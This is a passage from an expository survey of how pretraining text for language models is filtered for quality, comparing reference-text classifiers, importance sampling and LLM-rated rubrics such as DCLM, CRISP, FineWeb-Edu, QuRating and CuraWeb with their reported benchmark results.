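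The method uses the typical page of the corpus, rather than Wikipedia, as its model of good text. When Seo and colleagues mixed Chinese Wikipedia articles into English text at 1 per cent of its size, the filter marked nearly all of the articles as outliers. Above 20 per cent, it marked about a tenth, as a random filter would have. The researchers count this as an advantage, since a model can't learn Chinese from a handful of pages. But the articles were equally good at either size, so in this case the filter was measuring how much similar text the corpus contained.

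### From encyclopedia to question and answer

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, used two kinds of resemblance to filter web text for Meta's LLaMA models. They first ran five Common Crawl snapshots through CCNet and removed low-quality pages using its perplexity scores. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random pages, and discarded every page it did not classify as a reference.

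This slightly changed what counted as good text. A page no longer had to read like an encyclopedia article, as long as it resembled the sources that Wikipedia's editors cite. The examples were now chosen by those editors instead of Reddit's voters, and editors choose sources to support facts and have no reason to cite something because it is funny. Text selected this way made up 67 per cent of LLaMA's training mix. Another 15 per cent came from C4, which is filtered with surface rules, because the team had found that using web text prepared in different ways improved results.

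The DCLM classifier uses reference text that is less like an encyclopedia. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) trained it with fastText on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples and half negative. Some of the positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, mostly written by language models, that developers use to teach chatbots to follow requests. The rest were high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The negative examples were a random sample from the team's reproduction of RefinedWeb, so they had already passed the surface rules. The filter keeps the highest-scoring 10 per cent of documents.

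WebText used Reddit votes to select links to other sites, while DCLM used them to select explanations written on Reddit itself.

To compare reference texts, Li and colleagues changed the positive examples and left everything else the same. They trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on each selection and averaged its accuracy over 22 tasks, again with 0 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect score:

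| Positive examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, as an approximation of GPT-3's | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

At the same scale, a model trained on the original RefinedWeb, with no quality classifier, scored 36.9. Choosing pages for their resemblance to Wikipedia alone, or to pages Reddit users had liked, seems to have worked slightly worse than using no classifier. The comparison is loose because the classifiers filtered a reproduction of RefinedWeb, and Li and colleagues say they could not sufficiently explore how much results vary between training runs. A gap of one point may be chance, but the 3.5-point lead for questions and answers is harder to attribute to chance.

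A later experiment had a similar result. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) selected 40 per cent of a web corpus by several methods and trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens. Average accuracy on seven language tasks was 50.2 per cent with the DCLM classifier, 47.7 per cent with random selection and 44.8 per cent with DSIR, which matches n-gram frequencies to reference text, here Wikipedia and books.

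Wikipedia can still be a useful reference, though. In tests by Seo and colleagues that used Wikipedia and books as the reference, models trained on text selected by either DSIR or a fastText classifier beat those trained on unfiltered text. Seo's models were trained on a tenth as much text as Ma's, and from a different corpus.

Questions and answers may make better examples because of how they explain things. An encyclopedia article on the colour of the sky might begin by defining Rayleigh scattering, while an ELI5 answer is more likely to start from what the reader can see and work towards the cause, with words such as "you", "because" and "so". A classifier trained on such answers will tend to score tutorials, advice and forum explanations above lists of facts about people and places. A model trained on the pages it selects therefore gets many more examples of a problem followed by its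 solution.

Most benchmarks also consist of questions, so part of the gain may come from practice with the format. Benchmark scores alone can't separate this from better knowledge or reasoning. The distinction may hardly matter to a developer who wants a chatbot, but it matters to anyone who treats the resemblance score as a general measure of good writing.

Ma and colleagues call the DCLM classifier the prevailing quality filter, and they argue that the narrow range of its examples is a drawback. They measured how well their models predicted program code in bits per byte, a form of loss, so lower is better. The model trained on the classifier's selection scored 2.67, compared with 2.56 for a method designed to select varied documents. The gap shrank but did not disappear when they added code to make up 30 per cent of the training text. They conclude that the classifier systematically leaves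 out pages related to code. But the classifier's selection still did better on code than a random selection, which scored 2.73.

Seo and colleagues trained their own classifier using DCLM's recipe and read the pages it scored lowest and highest. Many pages that it gave a 0 per cent probability of being high quality were well written, especially those that resembled news articles, such as a report on what fashion and cosmetics companies had donated during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many pages with a probability of 100 per cent were noise or nonsense. The team checked the code and found no mistake.

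They offer an explanation for each error. News is common in RefinedWeb, which supplied the negative examples, and largely absent from OpenHermes and ELI5, which supplied the positive ones, so the classifier may have learned to treat news style as a sign of low quality. OpenHermes also contains much code and mathematics. A small classifier that counts words and symbols can't check whether a formula makes sense, so it may score any dense string of symbols as if it were valid code or mathematics.

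Seo and colleagues give examples but no counts, and they used a retrained copy of DCLM's classifier, so it is unknown how often these errors occur in DCLM's own corpus. The Iocaine test, in which DCLM's classifier accepted most of the generated nonsense, is independent evidence for the second error. The first error is close to the reverse of what Gururangan and colleagues found with their reconstruction of GPT-3's filter, which responded to news style whether or not the outlet was reliable. The cut-off makes the reversal more severe, because DCLM's rule always discards a news article that scores zero, whereas GPT-3's random rule would have kept about one in 500.

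## What a resemblance score selects

Developers who filter by reference text often reason that they would train on the reference text itself if there were enough of it, so they use a classifier to find similar text on the web. *The data-quality illusion* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) tested this reasoning and found that models trained on the selected pages did better on benchmarks but often became worse at predicting the reference text. The paper's 2026 revision is titled *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*.

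### Ranking by a ratio

Suppose a classifier learns from equal numbers of reference documents and web documents, and that it is ideal, so its probabilities are exactly right. Let $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the probability of document $x$ under the reference text and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ its probability under the web pool. By Bayes' rule, its score is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{1 + r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

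The score rises whenever the ratio $r$ rises, so both rank pages in the same order. A page gets a high score if its kind is much more common in the reference text than on the web. A kind of page that is common in both gets a middling score at best.

Here is an invented example with two kinds of page:

| | A: news reports | B: physics answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the reference text | 0.04 | 0.01 |
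| Share of the web pool | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| Ratio | 0.5 | 5 |
| Score | 0.33 | 0.83 |

B ranks far above A, the news reports, although A is four times as common in the reference text. No threshold reproduces that 4-to-1 mix. At 0.5, the filter discards every news report. At 0.3, it keeps both kinds, but in the proportions they have on the web, 40 to 1.

The same holds in general. If the filter keeps pages whose ratio is at least $\tau$, the distribution of the kept text is

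$$p_{\text{kept}}(x) \propto \mathbf{1}[r(x) \geq \tau]\, p_{\text{web}}(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[r(x) \geq \tau]}{r(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

The right-hand side is the reference distribution with two changes. The cut-off removes every kind of reference document with a ratio below $\tau$, and the division by $r$ gives the most weight to the kinds that only just pass. Nait Saada and colleagues therefore describe the method as implicitly filtering the reference set as well as the web.

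The ratio is older than large language models. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, looked for sentences in a news corpus that would help a model predict the proceedings of the European Parliament. They argued that if the news corpus contains a hidden portion of parliamentary language, the probability that a sentence belongs to that portion is proportional to the same ratio. They adjusted the ratio for length because the raw version favoured very short sentences and worked no better than random selection.

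Their method brought the model closer to its reference text. A model trained on the whole news corpus had a perplexity of 135 on parliamentary text. Choosing the sentences that were most likely under a parliamentary model lowered this to 124, and choosing by the ratio lowered it to 101 with less than 7 per cent of the corpus. But the 101 came from the best of several cut-offs, judged by perplexity on the parliamentary text. A developer who sets the cut-off by benchmark scores, or by the size of corpus needed, does not check whether the model gets closer to the reference text. Axelrod (2017), in *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data*, warned that sentences selected this way are not guaranteed to cover the reference text.

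### Better answers, worse predictions

Nait Saada and colleagues ran the check with modern classifiers. They started from RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, and used five reference sets:

- OpenOrca, 3 million documents written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4
- KnowledgePile, 1 million scientific blog posts and papers
- OpenHermes and ELI5, the pair behind the DCLM classifier
- OpenWebMath, 6.3 million mathematical web pages
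- ARC-Easy, a benchmark of about 2,250 school science questions

For each set, they trained a classifier on embeddings and kept the highest-scoring fraction $k$ of the web pool. They then trained models with 350 million parameters on 8 billion tokens of the kept text, without repeating any, and measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy and loss on the reference set.

Accuracy generally rose as $k$ became smaller, except with OpenWebMath, where the strictest filters lowered it, probably because the selected pages were too specialized. For every reference set except ARC-Easy, loss on that set fell under mild filtering and rose again under strict filtering. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web. Accuracy and loss improved together only when ARC-Easy served as its own reference.

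Loss on the reference set shows how well the kept text matches it. If a model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, its loss per document is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{ref}}\left[-\log p_{\text{kept}}(x)\right] = H(\text{ref}) + \text{KL}(\text{ref} \,\|\, \text{kept})$$

The entropy of the reference text, $H(\text{ref})$, doesn't depend on the filter. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and very large when the kept text lacks something common in the reference, as with the news reports in the example. A model with 350 million parameters is far from a perfect learner, so its limits may account for some of the rise in loss.

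To find out where the loss rose, the team sorted KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss on the top group fell steadily, while loss on the bottom group rose sharply. The U-shape is the average of these curves. The team also further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on either all of KnowledgePile or its top tenth, using the same number of tokens. Only the top tenth improved the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy.

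This explains how a model can answer more questions correctly while predicting the reference set less well. Strict filtering favours the part of the reference set least like the ordinary web, which happens to suit the benchmark. Nait Saada and colleagues go further and argue that reference documents resembling web text are probably of lower quality, because the web contains so much noise. That is plausible for a garbled document, but a good news report also resembles web text, because the web contains a lot of news.

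A resemblance score can also reflect incidental differences between the reference and the web. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, so the OpenOrca classifier gave short pages higher scores. Changing which OpenOrca documents went into the training set did not remove this bias, but choosing shorter web pages as negative examples did. The KnowledgePile classifier did not have this bias.

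The team ran most of its experiments on ARC-Easy because even small models beat random guessing on it. Results on other benchmarks were noisier, and no reference set was best on all of them, although OpenHermes with ELI5 was a good choice across tasks.

Despite the U-shape, a strict filter can also move a model closer to the reference. Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling*, used the same web corpus and the same type of classifier, and kept only 2.5 per cent of the text. Their references were Wikipedia, medical papers and a question-and-answer site for programmers. For all three, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered text predicted the reference better than one trained on unfiltered text. After a little further training on the reference itself, its perplexity was 7.8 on Wikipedia, compared with 8.5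 for the unfiltered model, and 5.2 on the medical papers, compared with 6.3. The result may differ from the OpenOrca one because each of these references comes from a single source with a fairly uniform style, while OpenOrca covers many topics and tasks. The models were also larger than those in the OpenOrca experiment and trained on 15 times as much text.

### Matching the reference on purpose

Importance sampling also uses the ratio, but it aims to reproduce the mix of the reference text. A program draws pages at random, with chances proportional to their ratios, rather than keeping every page above a cut-off. In the example, news reports make up 0.08 of the web and have a ratio of 0.5, so their share of the draws is proportional to 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04. For physics answers, the figure is 0.002 × 5 = 0.01. The draws therefore have the same 4 to 1 mix of news reports to physics answers as the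 reference text.

The ratio is hard to estimate because almost no long document occurs twice. DSIR, the n-gram method that Ma and colleagues tested, estimates it from counts of single words and word pairs. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) designed DSIR partly because filters like GPT-3's give no guarantee about the distribution of the selected text, as they explain in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*.

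Grangier and colleagues use groups of similar passages instead, in a method they call CRISP:

1. A clustering program uses embeddings to divide the web passages into thousands of groups.
2. The program assigns each reference passage to the nearest group and counts how many fall into each.
3. During training, it picks a group with a probability equal to that group's share of the reference passages, then picks a random web passage from the group.

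If 3 per cent of the reference passages fall into a group, about 3 per cent of the training passages come from it, however rare or common the group is on the web. The method assumes that web and reference passages within a group are interchangeable. This assumption becomes unrealistic if there are too few groups, but if there are too many, a small reference set gives poor estimates of each group's share.

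When Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca as the reference, CRISP gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, as intended, but the classifier gave higher accuracy on ARC-Easy. When they used ARC-Easy as the reference, CRISP did better on both measures. Grangier and colleagues trained larger models and also got better results from CRISP with ARC-Easy questions as the reference. Their models answered 71.2 per cent correctly after CRISP, 68.2 per cent after classifier filtering and 58.4 per cent with unfiltered text.

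Matching the reference closely therefore helped most when the reference was the test, while a looser match worked better when the reference was only a stand-in for good text. This may also be why DSIR did worse than random selection in Ma and colleagues' experiment, which used Wikipedia and books as the reference.

Even reference text drawn from the target task doesn't always help. *DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) selected text from C4 using examples of four target tasks, and trained models with 125 million parameters on it. On a reading-comprehension task and a task about algorithms, neither DSIR nor a GPT-3-style classifier consistently beat random selection. *DsDm* suggests that overlap in words and phrases may not capture the instructions that define a task.

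### Is the reference text the better training text?

Real reference sets are usually too small to train a model on, so Nait Saada and colleagues built a large one. They trained a classifier with OpenOrca as the reference and kept the top 20 per cent of the web pool as the new reference set. They then trained a second classifier to distinguish this set from the pool, and kept the 1 per cent of pages it scored highest. A model trained on this 1 per cent reached 53.8 per cent accuracy, while a model trained on the new reference set reached 50.1 per cent.

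They conclude that filtered text can be better for training than the reference set, even when the reference set is large enough. But the reference set in this experiment was ordinary web text that had passed a mild filter, so the comparison shows that a strict filter beat a mild one, much as in the earlier experiments. It doesn't show that filtered web pages would beat the same amount of OpenOrca or textbooks.

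According to the revised paper, quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad text rather than by finding a small "golden" subset. The experiment only partly fits this claim. The top 20 per cent should already exclude most of the obvious junk, yet the stricter selection still raised accuracy by 3.7 points. The paper's other explanation, that the classifier selects text suited to common benchmarks, fits this gain better.

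*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) supports that explanation. Its method ranks web pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks and uses no collection of "good" text. Models trained on the selected pages needed about half as much computation to match the accuracy of models trained on DCLM's corpus.

### A definition based on learning

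If resemblance is a poor definition of quality, another is needed. Nait Saada and colleagues propose one that they call data-conditioning. One dataset is better conditioned than another if training on it produces a model that predicts the other dataset at least as well as a model trained on that other dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta^{n}_{\text{clean}}, D_{\text{dirty}}) \leq \mathcal{L}(\theta^{n}_{\text{dirty}}, D_{\text{dirty}})$$

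$\mathcal{L}(\theta, D)$ is the loss of model $\theta$ on dataset $D$, and $\theta^{n}_{\text{clean}}$ is a model trained on $n$ examples from the clean dataset.

Real training is imperfect and stops after a limited number of examples, so a model may learn grammar and facts so much faster from clean text that it predicts even dirty text better than a model trained on dirty text would. This could hardly happen with perfect training and plenty of data, because dirty text would then be the best preparation for predicting dirty text. Where it does happen, a developer with enough clean text has no reason to train on the dirty text.

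To test the definition, the team made versions of the web corpus with known amounts of damage by shuffling the tokens within some documents. The share of shuffled documents ranged from none to all. They trained a model on each version and measured its loss on every version.

Models trained on less scrambled text mostly had lower loss on more scrambled text than models trained on the more scrambled text itself. The main exceptions were models trained on no scrambled documents, presumably because they had never encountered a random sequence. The pattern changed little across models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With more training data, cleaner text helped in a narrower range of cases.

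They then used scores from the OpenOrca classifier in place of the amount of scrambling, and divided the web corpus into bands by score. This time the bands had no consistent order from clean to dirty. Bands with average scores were better conditioned than the bottom 30 per cent, as expected, but also than the top 5 per cent. In other words, a model trained on average-scoring pages predicted the top-scoring pages better than a model trained on those pages did. The team suggests the average bands may be more varied.

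This is good evidence that the classifier's scores don't form a single scale from dirty to clean, but not that the highest-scoring pages are bad. Scrambled documents differ from the originals only in the damage, whereas real pages also differ in subject and style. A collection of recipes and a collection of court judgments might both be excellent, yet training on either would prepare a model poorly to predict the other, so data-conditioning would not rank one above the other. Data-conditioning also measures loss, whereas the improvement from strict filtering was in benchmark accuracy.

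A perplexity filter would rate the bus driver's post in Yorkshire dialect as poor. Under data-conditioning, however, Yorkshire writing would count as dirtier than standard English only if a model trained on standard English predicted Yorkshire writing at least as well as a model trained on the same amount of Yorkshire writing did.

### Changing the mix of topics and formats

A filter can raise benchmark scores without choosing better pages on any subject. It may simply let in more science and fewer product listings. If $g$ is the group that page $x$ belongs to, such as tutorials about health, the ratio splits into two factors:

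$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(g)}{p_{\text{web}}(g)} \times \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid g)}{p_{\text{web}}(x \mid g)}$$

The factor on the left is the same for every page in the group, so only the factor on the right can distinguish a good health tutorial from a bad one.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a filter's benefit comes from the mix of topics and formats alone. They sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials, comment sections and academic writing, using small classifiers trained on labels from a large language model. They then studied two quality filters, the DCLM classifier and FineWeb-Edu's classifier for educational value.

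For each filter, they worked out the mix of topics and formats in the pages it selected. They then drew random pages from the unfiltered corpus in the same proportions, so that the new selection had the filter's mix but not its choice of individual pages. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens of each selection, and averaged their accuracy over nine benchmarks:

| Training text | Average accuracy (%) | Share of the filter's gain | Perplexity on held-out text |
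|---|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 51.6 | – | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu's selection | 54.2 | 100% | 14.7 |
| Random pages in FineWeb-Edu's mix | 53.8 | 84% | 12.9 |
| DCLM's selection | 55.1 | 100% | 14.0 |
| Random pages in DCLM's mix | 52.8 | 35% | 12.5 |

Most of FineWeb-Edu's gain came from changing the mix of categories, while DCLM's depended more on which pages it selected within each category. Wettig and colleagues suggest that the DCLM classifier may respond to things their categories miss, such as spelling or factual errors. Since it works from words and word pairs, it could detect misspellings much more easily than false statements. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from small differences, with FineWeb-Edu's whole gain being 2.6 points.

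Both filters also raised perplexity on held-out text, so the models with higher benchmark scores were worse at predicting that text. Copying only the mix raised perplexity much less.

Both filters increased the share of science, health, history and politics, but DCLM kept more pages about entertainment and games, and more comment sections and creative writing. The best mix the team found depended on the benchmark. For MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, it had much more science and technology, while for HellaSwag it had more pages on hobbies, home and fashion, and many more tutorials.

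FineWeb-Edu's selection lowered HellaSwag accuracy from 57.5 to 56.0 per cent. The team then used the same classifier to choose pages within each group, but set the size of each group to suit both benchmarks. HellaSwag accuracy rose to 62.5 per cent, while MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 34.3 to 34.2 per cent. Ettinger and colleagues took the 24 topics in the Olmo 3 pipeline from this work.

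## Ratings of text by language models

Instead of collecting examples of good text, a developer can describe good text in words and have a large language model judge pages against the description. This usually takes five steps:

1. The developer writes a rubric, a set of instructions that explains what earns a high score.
2. A large language model uses the rubric to rate a sample of web pages.
3. A much smaller model learns to predict these ratings.
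4. The small model scores every page in the corpus.
5. The developer sets a threshold and discards the pages below it.

The small model is used because running a very large model on billions of pages would take too much computation. It is trained on pages and their ratings, without the rubric. Errors can therefore enter both when the large model applies the rubric and when the small model learns to imitate the large model's ratings.

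### FineWeb-Edu

Penedo and colleagues used this method to make FineWeb-Edu, a selection of the most educational pages in FineWeb. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 randomly chosen pages on a scale from 0 to 5. An additive scale worked best of the rating formats they tried. The model adds a point for each of five criteria the page meets, writes a short justification and gives the total. The team specified school-level teaching in the instructions so that the model would not favour very technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers.

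Suppose the retired bus driver writes this page, invented for the purpose:

> Why do you lurch forward when a bus brakes? You and the bus are moving at the same speed. The brakes slow the bus, but nothing slows you until you push against the seat or a handrail, so your body carries on. This is called inertia. In thirty years of driving I saw it spill a lot of tea. My book of bus stories is out now!

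| Point | A page earns it if it | The bus page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gives some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements | yes |
| 2 | covers matters relevant to education, even if superficially or in a muddled way | yes |
| 3 | is coherent, suits teaching and introduces key ideas from school curricula | yes |
| 4 | resembles a textbook chapter or tutorial, with substantial content and little that is irrelevant | no |
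| 5 | is outstanding for school teaching, with detailed reasoning and nothing off the subject | no |

On this reading the page scores 3, though Llama might rate it differently. The driver's post against the cut to his bus route would probably score 1 or 2, however good its arithmetic, because evening buses in Barnsley aren't a school subject.

None of the five criteria mentions accuracy. If the page explained inertia wrongly but just as clearly, it would meet the same criteria, and its score would fall only if Llama detected the error and deducted points without being instructed to. The scale also limits the score of advanced material. The fourth point requires ideas that are not too difficult for schoolchildren, so a clear university lecture on mechanics should score no higher than 3.

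The team trained a linear regression on embeddings of 410,000 of the rated pages to score the rest of FineWeb. The filter rounds each predicted score to a whole number and keeps pages with a result of at least 3, so a page with a raw score of 2.6 is kept.

The team tested the classifier on the other 50,000 pages, where its decisions had an F1 score of 82 per cent. F1 combines the share of kept pages that Llama had rated 3 or more with the share of pages rated 3 or more that the classifier kept. If the two shares were equal, Llama would have rated 18 per cent of the kept pages below 3. The team treated Llama's ratings as correct, so the score measures how closely the classifier matches them.

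Scoring all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on H100 GPUs. The filter kept 1.3 trillion tokens, removing about 91 per cent of a corpus that FineWeb's surface rules had already filtered.

Penedo and colleagues then trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of each corpus. Accuracy rose from 33 to 37 per cent on MMLU's exam questions and from 46 to 57 per cent on ARC's school science questions. The average over all benchmarks rose by only about 2 per cent, so scores on most other tests rose little or fell. They chose the threshold of 3 because it best balanced scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning against scores on other tests, such as HellaSwag.

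A rubric about school teaching might be expected to help most with school science. *Organize the Web* found that most of the filter's benefit came from its mix of topics and formats, and the perplexity of the two models on different kinds of text fits that finding:

| Text | Model trained on FineWeb | Model trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on fields of mathematics | 12.7 | 9.9 |
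| Wikipedia on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Ordinary web pages | 14.5 | 18.3 |

The FineWeb-Edu model predicts Wikipedia articles about mathematics much better and those about entertainment much worse, even though the two sets have a similar style.

### Comparing pages in pairs

A model that grades pages one at a time has to apply the same standard to every page. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, had a model compare pages in pairs instead. In one test, they ranked ten documents by writing style, then had GPT-3.5 both grade each document from 1 to 10 and compare all 45 pairs. The grades scored 0.61 for agreement with their ranking and the comparisons scored 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ten documents are very few, and newer models may be better at grading.

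They used four questions, each about a different quality:

- **Writing style:** which text is more polished and beautiful?
- **Facts and trivia:** which contains more facts, especially obscure ones?
- **Educational value:** which has more, for example through clear explanations or step-by-step reasoning?
- **Required expertise:** which takes more prior knowledge to understand?

GPT-3.5 answered each question for 250,000 pairs of extracts. Language models tend to favour a text because of its position, so the team presented every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

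The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns such comparisons into a score for each text. If texts $A$ and $B$ have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the probability that the judge prefers $B$ is

$$p(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_B - s_A)}}$$

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. If the judge prefers $B$ to $A$ 73 per cent of the time, $B$ scores 1 higher than $A$. If it prefers $C$ to $B$ 88 per cent of the time, $C$ scores 2 higher than $B$ and therefore 3 higher than $A$. The formula predicts that the judge would prefer $C$ to $A$ 95 per cent of the time, although the judge never compared them.

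Wettig and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to score each text on each quality, so that the difference between two texts' scores matched GPT-3.5's answers as closely as possible. The model predicted over 93 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers on pairs it had not seen. They then used it to score 260 billion tokens.

Keeping only the top-scoring texts would have made the selection narrow, so they also tried drawing texts at random with probabilities that depend on the score:

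$$p(x) \propto e^{s(x)/\tau}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the score affects which texts are selected. At $\tau = 2$, a text that scores 2 points higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn next, and at $\tau = 1$ it is 7.4 times as likely. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the method selects only the texts with the highest scores.

For each quality, the team selected 30 billion tokens, trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters and averaged its results on ten benchmarks:

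| Quality | Highest scores only | Random draw, $\tau = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Required expertise | 43.9 | 46.0 |

A model trained on randomly selected text scored 44.9, and one trained on 50 per cent more of it scored 46.8. Sampling texts by educational value instead raised the score almost as much as the extra text did. Sampling by writing style raised it by 0.1 points, and keeping only the best-written texts lowered it by 1.5 points.

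This is awkward for anyone who uses "high quality" to mean "well written". One possible explanation is that the ten benchmarks test reading, common sense and knowledge, not whether a model writes well. In one test that did involve writing, the team trained the models further to follow instructions, and GPT-4 compared their responses with those of the model trained on randomly selected text. Only the educational-value model had a clear lead, winning 57.3 per cent of the time. But GPT-4 judged how good the responses were overall, so the effect on prose style is still unknown.

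Of the four models trained on text sampled by a quality rating, the one that used ratings of writing style had the lowest perplexity on held-out text, 8.90 compared with 8.96 for random selection. Keeping only the highest-rated text raised perplexity above 10.5 for all four qualities, which suggests that this text covered too little of what people write.

The educational scores were also flawed, since some texts with high scores were about schools or universities but didn't teach anything. Wettig and colleagues suggest that a better prompt or a stronger judge might fix this.

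### The same pages under two rubrics

The choice of quality made a large difference in *QuRating*, but two differently worded rubrics can lead to similar overall results. In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) compared FineWeb-Edu's rubric with their own general one, which describes a varied corpus for teaching a model language and common sense.

One method uses a tree of clusters instead of a small classifier. A program groups similar passages into large clusters and divides those into smaller ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then rates a sample of 100 passages from a cluster. If the average is clearly high or clearly low, the program applies that rating to the whole cluster. Otherwise, it moves on to the smaller clusters inside. Gemini rated fewer than a tenth of the passages.

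The team trained models of three sizes on text from three corpora and compared them with models trained on unfiltered text. These are the average relative gains on four of the eight benchmarks, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Educational rubric | General rubric | FineWeb-Edu's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 14.0 | 10.3 | 11.0 |
| MMLU | 4.5 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| HellaSwag | 2.4 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 1.4 | 2.8 | −0.3 |

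On average over all eight, the educational rubric gained 4.4 per cent and the general one 4.6. The educational rubric helped more with school and exam questions and the general one with common sense, so the wording mattered more than the similar averages suggest.

Both rubrics beat FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which gained 1.3 per cent on average. But that classifier was trained on Llama's ratings rather than Gemini's, so the rubrics' advantage may come from a better rating model as well as from the clusters. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore call the comparison inconclusive.

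### Nine ratings for each page

A single score can hide a serious fault behind a strength, or the reverse. For CuraWeb (July 2026), Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 500,000 pages on nine dimensions and trained a 300-million-parameter model to reproduce the ratings. Safety is rated yes or no, and the other eight dimensions are rated from 0 to 3.

A page is removed if it falls below the minimum rating for writing, coherence, completeness or safety. The ratings for knowledge, educational value, practical helpfulness and reasoning are added up to measure content value, and pages with a total of 1 or less are also removed. For the remaining pages, this total counts for 60 per cent of a sampling weight, and the other 40 per cent depends on how much a page adds to the variety of the corpus. The ninth dimension, logicality, has no role in the detailed description of the filtering or the weighting.

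A page with unreadable text therefore fails however good its reasoning is, but a page can still rank near the top despite a few clumsy sentences. This method suits the bus driver's post better than a test of educational value alone, because the post's passenger counts and its answer to the obvious objection should earn points for reasoning. The post would still need adequate ratings for writing, and a model might count its dialect spellings as errors.

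Some of the dimensions correlate strongly, although Li and colleagues describe them as largely independent. Writing and coherence correlate at 0.69, as do knowledge and reasoning. Writing and educational value correlate at only 0.17, which may be partly why selecting for style did so little in *QuRating*. If the best-written pages are hardly more educational than the rest, selecting them will add few explanations to the training data.

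In the team's experiments, adding the model-based filter to the surface rules left benchmark results about the same. Replacing weighted sampling with uniform sampling noticeably lowered them, but the weights combine content value and variety, so the drop can't be attributed to either alone.

Li and colleagues also scored other corpora for content value and trained models with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of each:

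| Corpus | Content value | Average over ten benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.610 | 44.26 |
| CuraWeb | 0.521 | 48.07 |
| Dolma 3 (used for Olmo 3) | 0.457 | 45.30 |
| DCLM | 0.448 | 46.25 |
| Nemotron-CC | 0.392 | 45.73 |

FineWeb-Edu had the highest ratings but produced the worst model. Li and colleagues attribute the model's poor performance to the dataset's narrow range, since its three largest subject categories make up 48.2 per cent of its pages, compared with 26.5 per cent in CuraWeb. A model may learn little more from a thousand excellent pages on photosynthesis than from the first fifty, but each page is rated separately, so the ratings don't reflect this repetition.

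However, MMLU alone accounts for half of the gap between FineWeb-Edu and CuraWeb. Without it, FineWeb-Edu would still trail by about 2 points. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 28.0 per cent on MMLU, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, although MMLU was one of the tests on which Penedo and colleagues had found a clear benefit. The two teams used different models and test procedures.

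### The same facts in Wikipedia style

If a classifier measures educational value, its score should depend mostly on what a page teaches. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested this in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* by changing the style of pages but not their content. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 random pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, add nothing and stay within 10 per cent of the original length.

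They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two classifiers derived from Nemotron-CC, which combines several classifiers. All three use the same embedding model.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages newly admitted at threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, "Mixtral" version | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, "Nemotron" version | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

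The paper's abstract gives about 7 per cent for FineWeb-Edu, but the results section gives 6 per cent for FineWeb-Edu and about 7 for the Mixtral version. Even 6 per cent is a lot for a filter that normally keeps about 9 per cent of the text. Scores rose on average in all 26 subject areas the researchers tested with FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

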